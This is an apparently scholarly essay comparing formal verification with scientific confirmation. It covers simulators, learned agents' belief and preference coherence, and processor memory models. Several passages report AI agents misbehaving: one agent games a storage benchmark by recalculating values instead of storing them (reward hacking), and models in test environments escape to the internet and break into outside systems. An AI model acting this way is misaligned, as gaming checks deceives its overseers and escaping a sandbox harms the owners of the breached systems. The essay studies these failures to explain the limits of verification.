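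Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving simulators, Vista and Epona. The one with the better video quality was worse at following the actions it was given. This shows that realistic video doesn't guarantee realistic reactions, though two simulators are too few to establish how common the problem is. The higher levels are still mostly plans. Oefinger and colleagues say that general methods for declaring and enforcing a simulator's limits don't yet exist, and that L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce.

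Even L4 may not be enough for the bound on failure. Suppose a simulator always shows half as many crashes as occur in reality. Its results correlate perfectly with real ones and rank policies correctly, but a safety calculation that uses its crash rate will be wrong by a factor of two. Engineers need real crash rates to correct this, and measuring them for very safe policies takes millions of trials.

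### Can anyone certify that the gaps are closed?

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that evidence can narrow the gap between a model and the world, but that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that this "model gap" has closed. The paper also describes a requirement gap, between the written requirements and what people want, and an evaluation gap, which exists when a program passes its checks but violates the written requirements under the model. A sound proof can close the evaluation gap. In the delivery robot example, the model gap threatens the model claim and the requirement gap threatens the intent claim.

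In one example, an AI agent was asked to speed up a program for storing data. The agent's version ran about six times as fast and passed every test, but it didn't store the data. The benchmark generated its values from a predictable formula, so the program kept only the starting number and recalculated the values on request. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the program must keep whatever customers give it. The test conditions also had a model gap, because real customers' data doesn't follow a formula.

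A gap may become visible only rarely. In another example, a review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models took part in evaluations. In three of them, a badly configured test environment let the models reach the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. If the risk had been the same in every run, a check of 10,000 runs would have had an 81% chance of finding no such incident.

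On the model gap, Krentsel and colleagues argue, much as Smith does, that no proof can show that a model's omissions are harmless. Testing in the real world avoids the model, but some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to try, others are unknown, and all of them may change later. On the requirement gap, they add that people often can't state a requirement until they see it violated. For example, someone may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent pays one out without it. A program trained to predict people's judgements would not close this gap, because it could match every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case.

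This argument succeeds if certifying means proving. But it doesn't rule out very good evidence for a limited claim, such as that a certain robot's brakes reach a deceleration of 1 m/s² on the dry floors of one building this year. Krentsel and colleagues allow for this, since they define assurance as justified confidence.

They allow an exception for tightly limited problems. An 8-bit adder should output (x + y) mod 256, and it has only 65,536 possible input pairs. If people want nothing else from it, and the circuit obeys fixed rules of Boolean logic, both gaps can be certified closed for that property. But a real circuit obeys those rules only within voltage and temperature limits that people find by measurement. For an adder on a workbench, the model gap is very small, but nobody has proved that it is closed.

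The argument is more damaging to guaranteed safe AI, which by definition requires a world model that covers every future effect relevant to safety. Nobody could prove that a model of a city does this. Representing uncertainty in the model helps with known unknowns, such as how slippery a floor might be. For effects that nobody has thought of, engineers can only set aside some probability, and they can't calculate the right amount from the model itself. The guarantee then holds only if the model's assumptions do, and comes with an estimate of the probability that they fail. It may still be more informative than a list of passed tests.

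Krentsel and colleagues recommend that when a deployed program misbehaves, a team work out whether the program, the requirements, the model or the checks were at fault. The team then revises whatever was wrong, verifies the program again and releases it gradually. Extra reviewers don't help much if they all read the same incomplete documents, because they need new evidence from users or from operation.

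It is less obvious how to tell whether a revision has narrowed a gap. After the collision on the wet floor, the delivery robot's engineers might add wet floors to the model and lower the speed cap to 1.5 m/s. This would remove one known error but might introduce another, for instance if the slower robot blocks a fire exit for longer. The engineers also cannot simply add the old robot's 10,000 clean journeys to the new one's record. Journeys on which the old robot never exceeded 1.5 m/s are still relevant, because the change would have made no difference to them. For the rest, the engineers need a reason to think that the new robot would have done at least as well, or they have to start counting again.

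## Do formal theories of belief and choice describe learned agents?

Some frameworks describe an agent by its beliefs, goals and choices instead of by physical quantities such as speed and braking. An engineer might want to prove, for example, that an assistant that handles refunds never pays one unless it believes the customer has returned the goods. No instrument measures beliefs, so she needs some other reason to think that the assistant has them and that they follow the framework's rules. The strength of that reason depends mainly on whether somebody programmed the agent's beliefs or training produced whatever it has instead.

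### Rules for believing, knowing, intending and preferring

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics describe an agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings, its desires (long-term goals) and its intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). Epistemic logic describes what an agent knows. Expected utility theory describes an agent's choices and gives each outcome a number, its utility, that represents how highly the agent ranks it. The table shows a typical axiom of each kind. Bp means that the agent believes p, Kp that it knows p, Ip that it intends p, and x ≻ y that it prefers x to y.

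| Subject | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq | An agent that believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q |
| Knowledge | Kp → p | Whatever an agent knows is true |
| Intention | Ip → ¬B¬p | An agent doesn't intend what it believes won't happen |
| Preference | (x ≻ y ∧ y ≻ z) → x ≻ z | An agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z |

Philosophers call the belief axiom "closure under implication". It follows from the usual definition of belief, by which an agent believes p when p is true in every situation compatible with its beliefs. If p and "p implies q" are both true in all those situations, so is q. The same definition implies that the agent believes every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no person or computer has it.

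The preference axiom is called transitivity. If an agent's preferences are transitive, and it can compare any two of a finite set of outcomes, then each outcome can be given a utility U so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y (x ≻ y). Expected utility theory adds that a gamble's utility must equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. A gamble with a 70% chance of an outcome with utility 10, and a 30% chance of one with utility 0, therefore has utility 7.

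### Agents with a list of beliefs

Programmers who write an agent in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language, decide what the agent's beliefs are. The agent stores them in a data structure and uses them to choose among plans that the programmers wrote. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes a rover that inspects steel drums of radioactive waste. If its sensors suggest an obstacle on the way to waypoint B, the rover adds a belief that there is an obstacle, which triggers a plan to go to waypoint C instead.

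The model checker AJPF can check, for example, whether the rover will eventually believe that it has reached its goal. "The rover believes p" has a definite truth condition, because it depends only on what the data structure contains and what the program derives from it. AJPF therefore doesn't have to assume closure, meaning that the rover believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If the rover stores "the corridor is blocked" and "if the corridor is blocked, the battery will run out", its program must still draw the conclusion before the rover believes that the battery will run out. AJPF also examines the code the agent will run, so nobody needs evidence that a separate description of its decisions is accurate.

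Dennis and Fisher report using AJPF on a program that ranked a robot's possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The program stored the tasks, and a simulator's predictions about their outcomes, as beliefs. A law might favour either task in a pair or neither, so three tasks, which form three pairs, gave 3³ = 27 combinations per law. AJPF searched all the possibilities and verified that the program chose a task that broke the third law, which tells a robot to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second law.

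The check could not show that the simulator's predictions were right. If the simulator predicts that a person will turn left and she turns right, the program may choose correctly given its beliefs and still let her get hurt. Programmers can make an agent's beliefs relate to each other by whatever rules they like, but they can't make Kp → p true with code alone, because it also depends on the world. Measuring how often the rover's beliefs are true requires observation, such as comparing its record of where it was with an independent record.

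### Looking for beliefs in a language model

A large language model has no such list. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces suitable text, and no programmer decides which numbers represent which belief. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained simple programs to predict a language model's preferences from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. But the claim that this internal activity amounts to a preference itself needs evidence.

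*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, whether a formal theory of belief and choice fits a language model is an empirical question, although people may disagree about how much predictability is enough.

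Suppose someone asks a language model how a charity should spend its money. The model chooses a clinic over a school, the school over a well, and the well over the clinic. No utilities fit these choices, because the clinic's utility would have to be greater than itself. However, a single cycle could easily arise by chance, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A system that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle one time in four.

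Repeating the questions gives better evidence. Suppose each pair is tested 100 times, and the clinic beats the school 70 times, the school beats the well 70 times, and the well beats the clinic 80 times. If the choices came from fixed utilities plus independent random noise with the same distribution for every option, the clinic should beat the well at least about 70 times. It wins only 20 times, which is far too few to be explained by chance.

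Suppose the refund assistant says that the customer returned the goods, and that a refund is due if she did, but denies that a refund is due. If it is certain of the first two statements, its beliefs violate closure. If it is only 90% sure of each, the laws of probability require it to be at least 80% sure that a refund is due. An assistant that says yes only when it is at least 85% sure could therefore say no without being inconsistent, but it would be inconsistent if it were only 30% sure that a refund is due.

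### How coherent are the preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, usually repeated it ten times, and fitted utilities to the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% if choices were random. Larger models also followed the expected-utility rule for gambles more closely. When models answered questions in their own words, the largest gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

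When a system had no clear favourite, the order of the options often decided its answer. GPT-4o tended to pick the option labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because treating such answers as 50–50 made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. They also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors or asked "which would you select?" instead of "which do you prefer?"

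Later work found preferences that depend more on the wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares 50 prompts and concludes that the choice of prompt strengthens or suppresses preferences by more than chance would explain. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a customer wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models how much the customer would pay for each item and, separately, how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

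The two kinds of answer should agree. If room X is worth $300 to the customer, room Y is worth $250, and both cost $200, then a direct comparison should rate X $50 better. But for five of the systems, no set of dollar values could reproduce the average answers in any of the nine test groups, and for the sixth, none could in four of the groups. The best-fitting values were typically off by 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19–45% for hotels. The two kinds of answer clearly favoured opposite offers in 6 of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 of 48 for GPT-5.5. The systems were judging somebody else's preferences, though, so the inconsistencies may be in their beliefs about the customer and not in their own preferences.

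Wording can't explain every inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven language models on four sets of 50 items and found violations of transitivity even when the wording and order were fixed. In one set, the models chose which of two people a runaway car would kill. GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

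Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may switch between several orderings, each of them consistent. Condorcet described a similar paradox of voting in the eighteenth century. Suppose a language model follows each of these orderings a third of the time:

| Ordering | Clinic or school? | School or well? | Well or clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, school, well | Clinic | School | Clinic |
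| School, well, clinic | School | School | Well |
| Well, clinic, school | Clinic | Well | Well |
| Most frequent answer | Clinic | School | Well |

Every ordering is transitive, but the most frequent answers form a cycle.

A mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single one. In the car dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B's choices seemed to reflect nearly three orderings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. But DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices seemed to reflect about three orderings even on the factual question of which of two cities has more people. Different values can't explain that, so some of the orderings may only reflect different ways of guessing. Gemma's choices also violated transitivity more than chance would explain, although a single ordering described them best, so a detectable violation need not be large.

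These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Chawla and colleagues' test also counts preferences that are weaker than they should be, even if they don't form a cycle. Their items were also more alike, and so easier to confuse. They compared two people in front of a car, while Mazeika and colleagues compared items as different as a parrot and a change in the law.

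An agent's choices may be very coherent and still be a poor guide to its behavior in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven language models' held-out choices. They then asked the same models for essays, translations and other documents, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the documents without knowing the outcome on offer. They preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better document 76.8% of the time, so they had been capable of better work.

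Perhaps the utilities don't guide the systems' behaviour, or perhaps the systems didn't take the offer seriously, in which case expected utility theory wouldn't predict extra effort. The experiment tests beliefs and utilities together, so Duhem's problem arises again. Zhou and Ackerman do have some evidence that the systems paid attention to such offers, because the work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful.

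### How coherent are the beliefs?

The best evidence for a good fit comes from Smolin and Wilder. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the secret werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers about probability and used that number to predict its decisions. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Adding a second number made no detectable difference.

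This shows that a single degree of belief can account for many decisions that depend on the same fact. It doesn't test closure, which relates beliefs about different facts.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing it. A system that is told that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that it is raining, should conclude that the ground is wet. It should reach the same conclusion if the rule is reworded as "if the ground is dry, it isn't raining." They wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. If its errors had been independent and equally common in every version, the figure would have been about 95%.

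GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in 86.6% of cases, and o4-mini, which OpenAI designed for reasoning, did so in 96.9%. When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, its overall score stayed the same. It improved on repeated negations but started to answer "cannot be determined" to many questions about "all" and "some" that did have an answer.

It isn't always clear which of an agent's outputs to treat as its belief. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B for the probability that a label was correct and the probability that it was not, which should add up to 1. When they took the probabilities from the system's first word, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write out the probabilities, both answers fell on the same side of 50% in only 57 pairs. They also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed a similar test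 almost perfectly.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger systems pass consistency checks on their stated beliefs more often than smaller ones. But *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that among systems trained only to predict the next word, larger ones satisfied some logical constraints less often. For example, a system should rate "alcohol" as a likely ending for a sentence about what is not safe to drink when driving, and as an unlikely one if the sentence lacks "not". These are predictions about what a text will say, however, and a system can predict a false sentence without believing it.

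### What to do about a poor fit

If the axioms allow no exceptions, the theories are false of learned agents, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute an axiom. People break the axioms too, although Ford and colleagues cite research that found clear violations of transitivity to be rare after allowing for random variation in people's answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in language models' beliefs, but treats the departures as something to study rather than a reason to abandon the framework. That is sensible for prediction, because a theory can predict well without being exactly true.

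An axiom that is only approximately true is much less useful in a proof, because the proof depends on the axiom having no exceptions and may apply it many times. Suppose that 97% of the time, an assistant draws the conclusion it should, and a proof about it relies on 20 such steps. If the failures are independent, the assistant gets all 20 steps right only 54% of the time. An engineer who had measured the 97% could predict a single step quite well but would have little reason to rely on the proof's conclusion.

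Another response is to treat the axioms as norms, so that a violation is a fault in the agent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes asserting a statement as taking on "epistemic obligations" to accept certain others. There is a good argument for transitivity as a norm. An agent with the cyclic preferences in the charity example might pay $1 to exchange the well for the school, $1 to exchange the school for the clinic, and $1 to exchange the clinic for the well. It would then have the well again and $3 less.

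The case for closure as a norm is weaker, because no agent could work out every consequence of its beliefs, and most aren't worth the effort. Even a good norm can't replace evidence about what an agent does, so the engineer can't assume that the assistant believes a refund is due just because it ought to.

She can also apply the theories only to the programmed parts around the language model. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* takes this approach, limiting neural networks to narrow tasks such as classifying images and leaving the main decisions to a BDI program. For refunds, a small Gwendolen program could block any payment unless it holds the belief "goods returned", which only the warehouse scanner can set. AJPF could then check that no refund goes out without this belief, even if the language model is incoherent.

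For someone who needs a proof, this is the best of the three responses, but the proof covers only what the program controls, not whether the language model tells customers the truth about their refunds. The guarantee also depends on where the program's beliefs come from. If the language model sets the belief "goods returned" after reading the customer's messages, the program can refund a persuasive customer who kept the goods and still satisfy its specification. The engineer would then have to measure how often the language model makes this mistake, including when customers try to cause it.

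## How verification differs from confirmation in physics

When an observation conflicts with a prediction, physicists revise their beliefs about the world, while engineers can also change the system they built. When astronomers found Uranus off its calculated course, they kept Newton's laws and inferred that there was another planet, Neptune. Positing an unseen planet did not work for Mercury, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's. An engineer whose robot has hit a cupboard may also have to revise her beliefs, for instance about the brakes, but she can fit better brakes too.

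### Changing the theory or changing the machine

According to Raymond Turner, engineers have this option because a specification is a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that something is a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact, meaning that they judge the artefact by it. Turner's *Computational Intention* discusses a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If a computer running it returns 3 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, nobody doubts the definition of a greatest common divisor, and someone has to fix the program or the computer. Turner adds that whether the physical device meets the definition is an empirical question that only experiments can settle.

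A software test checks the hypothesis that a program meets its specification. When the test fails, the engineer gives up that hypothesis, just as a scientist would after a failed experiment, and then repairs the program in the hope that it will meet the specification. The failure doesn't count against the specification, which was never a prediction. The encyclopedia is therefore not quite right to say that a failed test leads engineers to revise the system, whereas a failed experiment leads scientists to revise the hypothesis.

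Turner admits that this is an idealisation, because engineers sometimes revise the specification instead. It may misstate what the client wanted, or it may be too expensive or physically impossible to satisfy. Suppose a customer asks for a delivery robot that stops from 2 m/s in 10 cm. That takes a deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what rubber tyres can manage on a dry floor. The engineers will ask for a longer stopping distance because nobody can build the robot as specified, not because they have found the specification to be false.

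A proof also depends on a model of the program. Nicola Angius and Guglielmo Tamburrini compare the state-transition models that model checkers search with the models of empirical science. In their view, such a model is a hypothesis about everything the program might do, and engineers correct it when the program does something else. In *Software Verification and Scientific Methodology*, Angius (2011) gives the example of a traffic light whose three states are green, yellow and red. A model checker can establish that the light eventually turns red on every path through the model. For Angius, this is still only a hypothesis about the actual traffic light, and somebody has to test it by watching the light.

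A damaged circuit could leave a traffic light on yellow for ever. Modellers exclude this with a fairness constraint, which makes the model checker ignore any path on which it happens. Angius compares such constraints to the "other things being equal" conditions in many scientific laws. A modeller may also merge yellow and red into one state, "stop", to shorten the search, much as an astronomer ignores everything about a planet except its mass and shape. But the merged model would not show whether a light was stuck on yellow or had turned red.

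Turner's claim is about specifications and Angius's is about models, so both can be right. A counterexample from a model checker may call for repairing the system or correcting the model. If the checker finds a path on which the light never turns red, engineers can try to make the actual light follow it. They repair the light if they succeed, and correct the model if they find that the light can't behave that way.

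### Axioms for computer memory

Choosing between these responses is harder when the same axioms serve as both model and specification, as with the axioms that describe how processors use memory.

Suppose one processor core in the delivery robot handles the distance sensor and another runs the controller. The sensor core writes the new distance to memory and then sets a flag to show that the reading is ready. The controller's core detects the flag and reads the distance. It may get the old distance, because many chips save time by carrying out memory operations in a different order from the one in the program. Programmers can prevent this with a barrier, an instruction that makes the chip keep the program's order.

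A memory model is a set of axioms that specifies which results a chip may produce in such cases. Researchers compare it with actual chips by running litmus tests, which *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) describes as small programs that bring out particular unexpected behaviours. Proofs about multicore programs rely on the axioms to describe the chip, and manufacturers also use them to promise programmers how future chips will behave. If a chip breaks an axiom, either the axiom or the chip may be at fault.

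In 2007 Intel published an informal account of how its x86 processors order memory operations, and a group of researchers turned it into axioms. Paul Loewenstein then pointed out a litmus test on which an Intel Core 2 Duo produced a result that the axioms ruled out. The result was possible because a core can read its own latest write from a private buffer before the other cores can see it. Nobody treated this as a defect in the chip. Instead, Intel rewrote its account, and Owens, Sarkar and Sewell, in *A Better x86 Memory Model*, replaced the earlier axioms, which they conceded did not fit real hardware.

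Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues reported in *x86-TSO* (2010) that their new axioms agreed with the Intel and AMD processors on all the litmus tests they discussed and on others they had tried. They also checked 4,600 random instances of single instructions against a formal description of what each instruction does, and found no disagreement.

There was also a mismatch in the opposite direction. Intel's 2007 account allowed two cores to see two writes in opposite orders, but no chip the researchers tested did this, and some Java software apparently relied on it never happening. Intel and AMD later ruled it out in their manuals, turning an observed regularity into a guarantee, which astronomers can't do for the motion of planets.

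In *Herding Cats*, Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig (2013) ran far more tests. They began with one set of axioms for both IBM's Power processors and Arm processors, which most phones use.

| | Power | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Litmus tests | 8,117 | 9,761 |
| Tests in which a chip did something the axioms forbid | 0 | 1,500 |
| Tests in which the axioms allow something no chip did | 1,182 | 1,820 |

The 1,500 contradictions led to both responses. In some tests, a program read the same memory location twice and got the newer value first and the older one second. Arm acknowledged this as a bug in one of its processor designs, so the researchers kept the axiom that forbids it. Other tests were elaborate versions of the flag-and-distance program, with extra uses of the flag. Arm's designers said they wanted chips to be free to behave this way, so the researchers weakened the axioms. When they made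 the axioms permit both kinds of behaviour, only 31 contradictory tests were left. The paper doesn't give separate test counts for the bug and the weakened axioms, but it does report 37,907 forbidden executions. More than half broke only the axiom about single memory locations, and nearly all of those disappeared once the axiom exempted pairs of reads.

The response to a behaviour did not depend on how often it occurred. A simple test detected the double-read bug about 10 million times in 95 billion runs, while one of the behaviours that Arm's designers wanted occurred only about 153,000 times in 178 billion. The double read remained forbidden because the manufacturer rejected it. Some older processor architectures had officially allowed it, so whether it counts as a bug depends on the architecture.

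Alglave and colleagues believed that the remaining 31 contradictions were bugs too, partly because allowing some of these results would break the standard way of translating C++ programs for such chips. This practical consequence is a good reason for deciding what a chip should do, but a physicist could not reject a measurement for a reason of that kind. They also faced a small version of Duhem's problem, since the known bug might have disturbed their testing software.

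The last row of the table would worry a physicist more than it worried them, because a scientific theory that allows many things that never happen is usually too weak. A memory model may be too weak in the same way, but its designers may have allowed the unobserved behavior on purpose. Power's architects, for example, clearly allow one kind of reordering that none of the tested Power chips performed.

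When a chip doesn't match its specification, manufacturers often blame the chip. According to *ISAAC* (2025), Intel and AMD have together reported more than 2,600 errata, or published processor faults. Manufacturers can't easily alter a chip that is already in someone's phone, so some faults are never repaired and programmers have to work around them. Anyone who wants to prove something about their software then needs a model of the faulty chip, even though the specification still describes a sound one.

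### Every case in the model, some cases in the world

A proof about a memory model covers every result the axioms allow, while testing a chip shows only the results that occur during the test. Sewell and colleagues used one tool to calculate all the results their axioms allowed for a litmus test and another to run the test on real processors. In one test, an allowed result appeared only 4 times in 3.2 billion runs. If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after 100 million would have had about an 88% chance of missing it.

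Longer experiments have the same weakness. Apple's M-series processors can run a program under either Arm's memory model or one like Intel's. Nagarajan (2026), in *Do Apple M-Series Processors Enforce the Compound Memory Model?*, proposed a model that combines the two and ran 936 litmus tests on two Apple computers, 600 million times each. Neither computer did anything the combined model forbids. Both also seemed to preserve four orderings that the model doesn't require, but when Nagarajan ran the relevant tests about 40 times longer, one of the four occasionally failed on both machines. The shorter runs could have missed these failures because 600 million clean runs support an upper limit of only about 5 failures per billion. *QED* (2024) calls exhaustive testing of memory ordering unrealistic and proposes verifying the processor's design against its memory model instead.

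Verification differs from confirmation as proof differs from experiment, but physicists and verification researchers use both. Physicists can prove from Newton's laws that every planet in a closed orbit around a single star follows an ellipse, which covers infinitely many orbits that nobody has observed. They then observe a few planets. Verification researchers who follow Angius's advice also prove a result about all the paths in a model and then observe a few actual runs.

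An experiment can sometimes cover every input too, as with the 8-bit adder, but it tests only one circuit, at the temperature and voltage that circuit had during the experiment.

People tend to use proofs in physics and in verification for different purposes. An astronomer often derives an orbit to test the theory against observations, while an engineer derives a robot's stopping distance to avoid finding out by experiment whether it stops for a child. But space mission planners also rely on derivations from Newton's laws instead of a trial when they send a probe somewhere no probe has been.

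### Theories and assumptions that are slightly wrong

By modern measurements, Newton's theory gets Mercury's orbit wrong by about 43 seconds of arc per century. That is less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet travels in that time, so the theory is still very useful for predicting where Mercury will be. The theorem about the delivery robot seems much more fragile. It guarantees a stop within 3 m if the brakes achieve at least 1 m/s². If they achieve only 0.99 m/s², the theorem no longer applies, and its conclusion alone does not show whether the robot will stop in 3.02 m or go much farther.

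Engineers have two good ways to handle a brake test that comes out slightly below the original limit of 1 m/s². They can build in a safety margin. If the robot brakes for obstacles 4 m away, it will stop in time as long as its brakes achieve about 0.67 m/s². They can also prove a quantitative result. The formula 1 + 2/b gives the longest stopping distance in metres for any braking deceleration b, so it covers 0.99 m/s² (3.02 m) and 0.8 m/s² (3.5 m) as well as the original limit. Other quantitative methods calculate how close the robot comes to an obstacle, or how likely a violation is, rather than only whether a violation can occur.

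These replies work for braking because a small loss of grip adds only a little to the stopping distance. Software often doesn't degrade this gradually, and a program that is only slightly outside its assumptions may fail completely. For example, the largest number that fits into a 16-bit signed integer is 32,767, and a program that has to store 32,768 may crash, even though the number is too big by only one part in about 30,000. A margin can still help if the engineers know the range of likely numbers.

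A very small inaccuracy about memory ordering can do a lot of harm. Sewell and colleagues used their axioms to explain why a lock in the Linux operating system works. A lock lets only one thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) change certain data at a time. The thread that holds the lock writes the data, then marks the lock as free. The chip passes both writes to shared memory in order, so the next thread to take the lock sees the finished data.

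Suppose a chip reversed the two writes once in a billion times. The axiom would then be right 99.9999999% of the time, an excellent result for most physical theories. But on a server that releases locks a million times a second, the next thread could read unfinished data about once every 17 minutes. A quantitative analysis could at least predict this rate, unlike the original proof, which assumed that the chip never reversed the writes.

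Small errors can matter a lot in physics too. In weather forecasting, a tiny inaccuracy at the start can grow until the forecast is worthless within weeks. In both physics and verification, an approximately true assumption is good enough only if small errors have small effects. Digital systems contain far more places where a small error has a large effect.

### Laws that hold everywhere and machines that differ

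Physicists expect fundamental laws to hold everywhere and at all times, but engineers can't expect every machine that runs a verified program to follow the same rules. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* lists the sensor-and-flag result, in which the controller gets the old distance, as impossible on x86 chips but possible on Arm ones. If the delivery company switched its robots from x86 to Arm chips, it could introduce this error without changing the program.

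Chips also change over time. *Weak Memory Demands Model-based Compiler Testing* (2024) notes that older processors may not perform all the reorderings that their architecture allows. Testing a compiler on an old processor can therefore miss a bug that will appear on a new one. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor but crashes after a driver update reduces the available memory.

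Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, think that this problem mainly concerns AI. They write that the correctness of traditional software is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas robots work in surroundings that their designers know only partly. The history of x86 suggests that they overstate how well the machine is known, since researchers were still discovering in 2008 what x86 processors did, although a chip is still much easier to describe than a robot's surroundings, such as a hospital corridor.

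Many generalisations in physics are local too. Falling objects accelerate at about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles. Physicists explain the variation with laws that apply in both places, and engineers can similarly include the floor's grip in the robot's model. Unlike physicists, engineers can also make a generalisation true by changing the things it describes. A manufacturer can build a million chips to satisfy the same axioms, and a hospital can lay the same flooring in every corridor.

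That solution requires someone with the authority to impose the norm. Nagarajan describes the orderings that the proposed memory model does not require in separate models of the two Apple machines, and leaves the proposed model unchanged, because programmers should not rely on quirks that a later chip might lack. But Apple has never specified how its two memory modes work together. The proposed model is therefore still a well-tested hypothesis about Apple's chips, and a chip that violated it could be called defective only if Apple had adopted the model. The maintainers of mainline Linux have declined to support switching between the modes, partly because no specification defines what the x86-like mode guarantees.

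### When something searches for the model's mistakes

Mercury's orbit exposed a mistake in Newton's theory. Unlike a planet, an optimising agent can benefit from a mistake in the model or the specification, so it may find mistakes that ordinary use would hardly ever reveal.

In one clear case, an agent sped up a data store by recalculating the benchmark's values from their formula instead of storing them. Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking because the optimisation selected the program for an advantage it got from a gap in the requirements or the model. They distinguish it from a bug that slips through by bad luck, such as a lock that a programmer forgets and the tests don't catch. It would be reward hacking if an agent removed the lock because the program ran faster without it, and the test conditions never caused the clash that the lock prevents.

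Selection of this kind undermines the usual reasoning about rare errors. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the tests, which makes it faster than any legitimate program. An engineer who picks a candidate at random has a 0.01% chance of picking such a program. With the same tests and the same proportion of bad candidates, an agent that tries 100,000 candidates independently and keeps the fastest has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

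An agent can exploit a weakness in an assumption without detecting it. Suppose the delivery robot's planner also chooses routes and keeps learning from its journey times. People avoid freshly mopped corridors, so those corridors are the quickest. During the trials, one journey in a hundred crossed a wet floor, but a planner that has learned to prefer empty corridors might cross one on every third journey. The engineers' estimate of how often their braking assumption would fail was accurate for the planner they tested, but it would then be far too low.

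Whether a proof would have prevented the trick with the data store depends on the model. Suppose the specification requires every read to return the value last written. If the model lets customers write any value, the agent's program fails verification because it can't recalculate a value it had no way of predicting. If the model instead includes the benchmark's formula, the same program passes, and the proof is valid. A correct proof rules out violations of the specification within the model, so an agent can gain by unwanted means only through something the model or the specification leaves out.

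Proof can establish claims that sampling cannot. Cryptographers, for example, can prove that no attacker with limited computing power can break a certain code, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as they think. No series of trial attacks could establish that. Attackers have responded by exploiting what the proof's model leaves out, for instance by measuring how long a device takes to decrypt a message and working out the key from the delays. Agents can also act in ways a model leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems, apparently to cheat.

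Evolution is the best counterexample from nature. If an antibiotic kills all but one bacterium in a million, the survivors multiply, and the drug may hardly affect the population in the next trial. This happens without the bacteria wanting anything. In physics, the physicists do the optimising, and someone who tries enough formulas will find one that fits the existing data by accident. They can guard against that by predicting new measurements, because the planets won't adjust to the formula. A new measurement gives less protection against an agent that keeps learning after engineers take the measurement.

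### Differences of kind and of degree

Engineers judge whether a machine behaves as it should, a question that does not arise for planets. More evidence would not remove this difference, since Arm's engineers and the researchers who tested their chips could agree on every measurement and still have to decide which results to call bugs. Some other sciences also make such judgments. A doctor who finds an irregular heartbeat, for example, treats the patient instead of revising cardiology.

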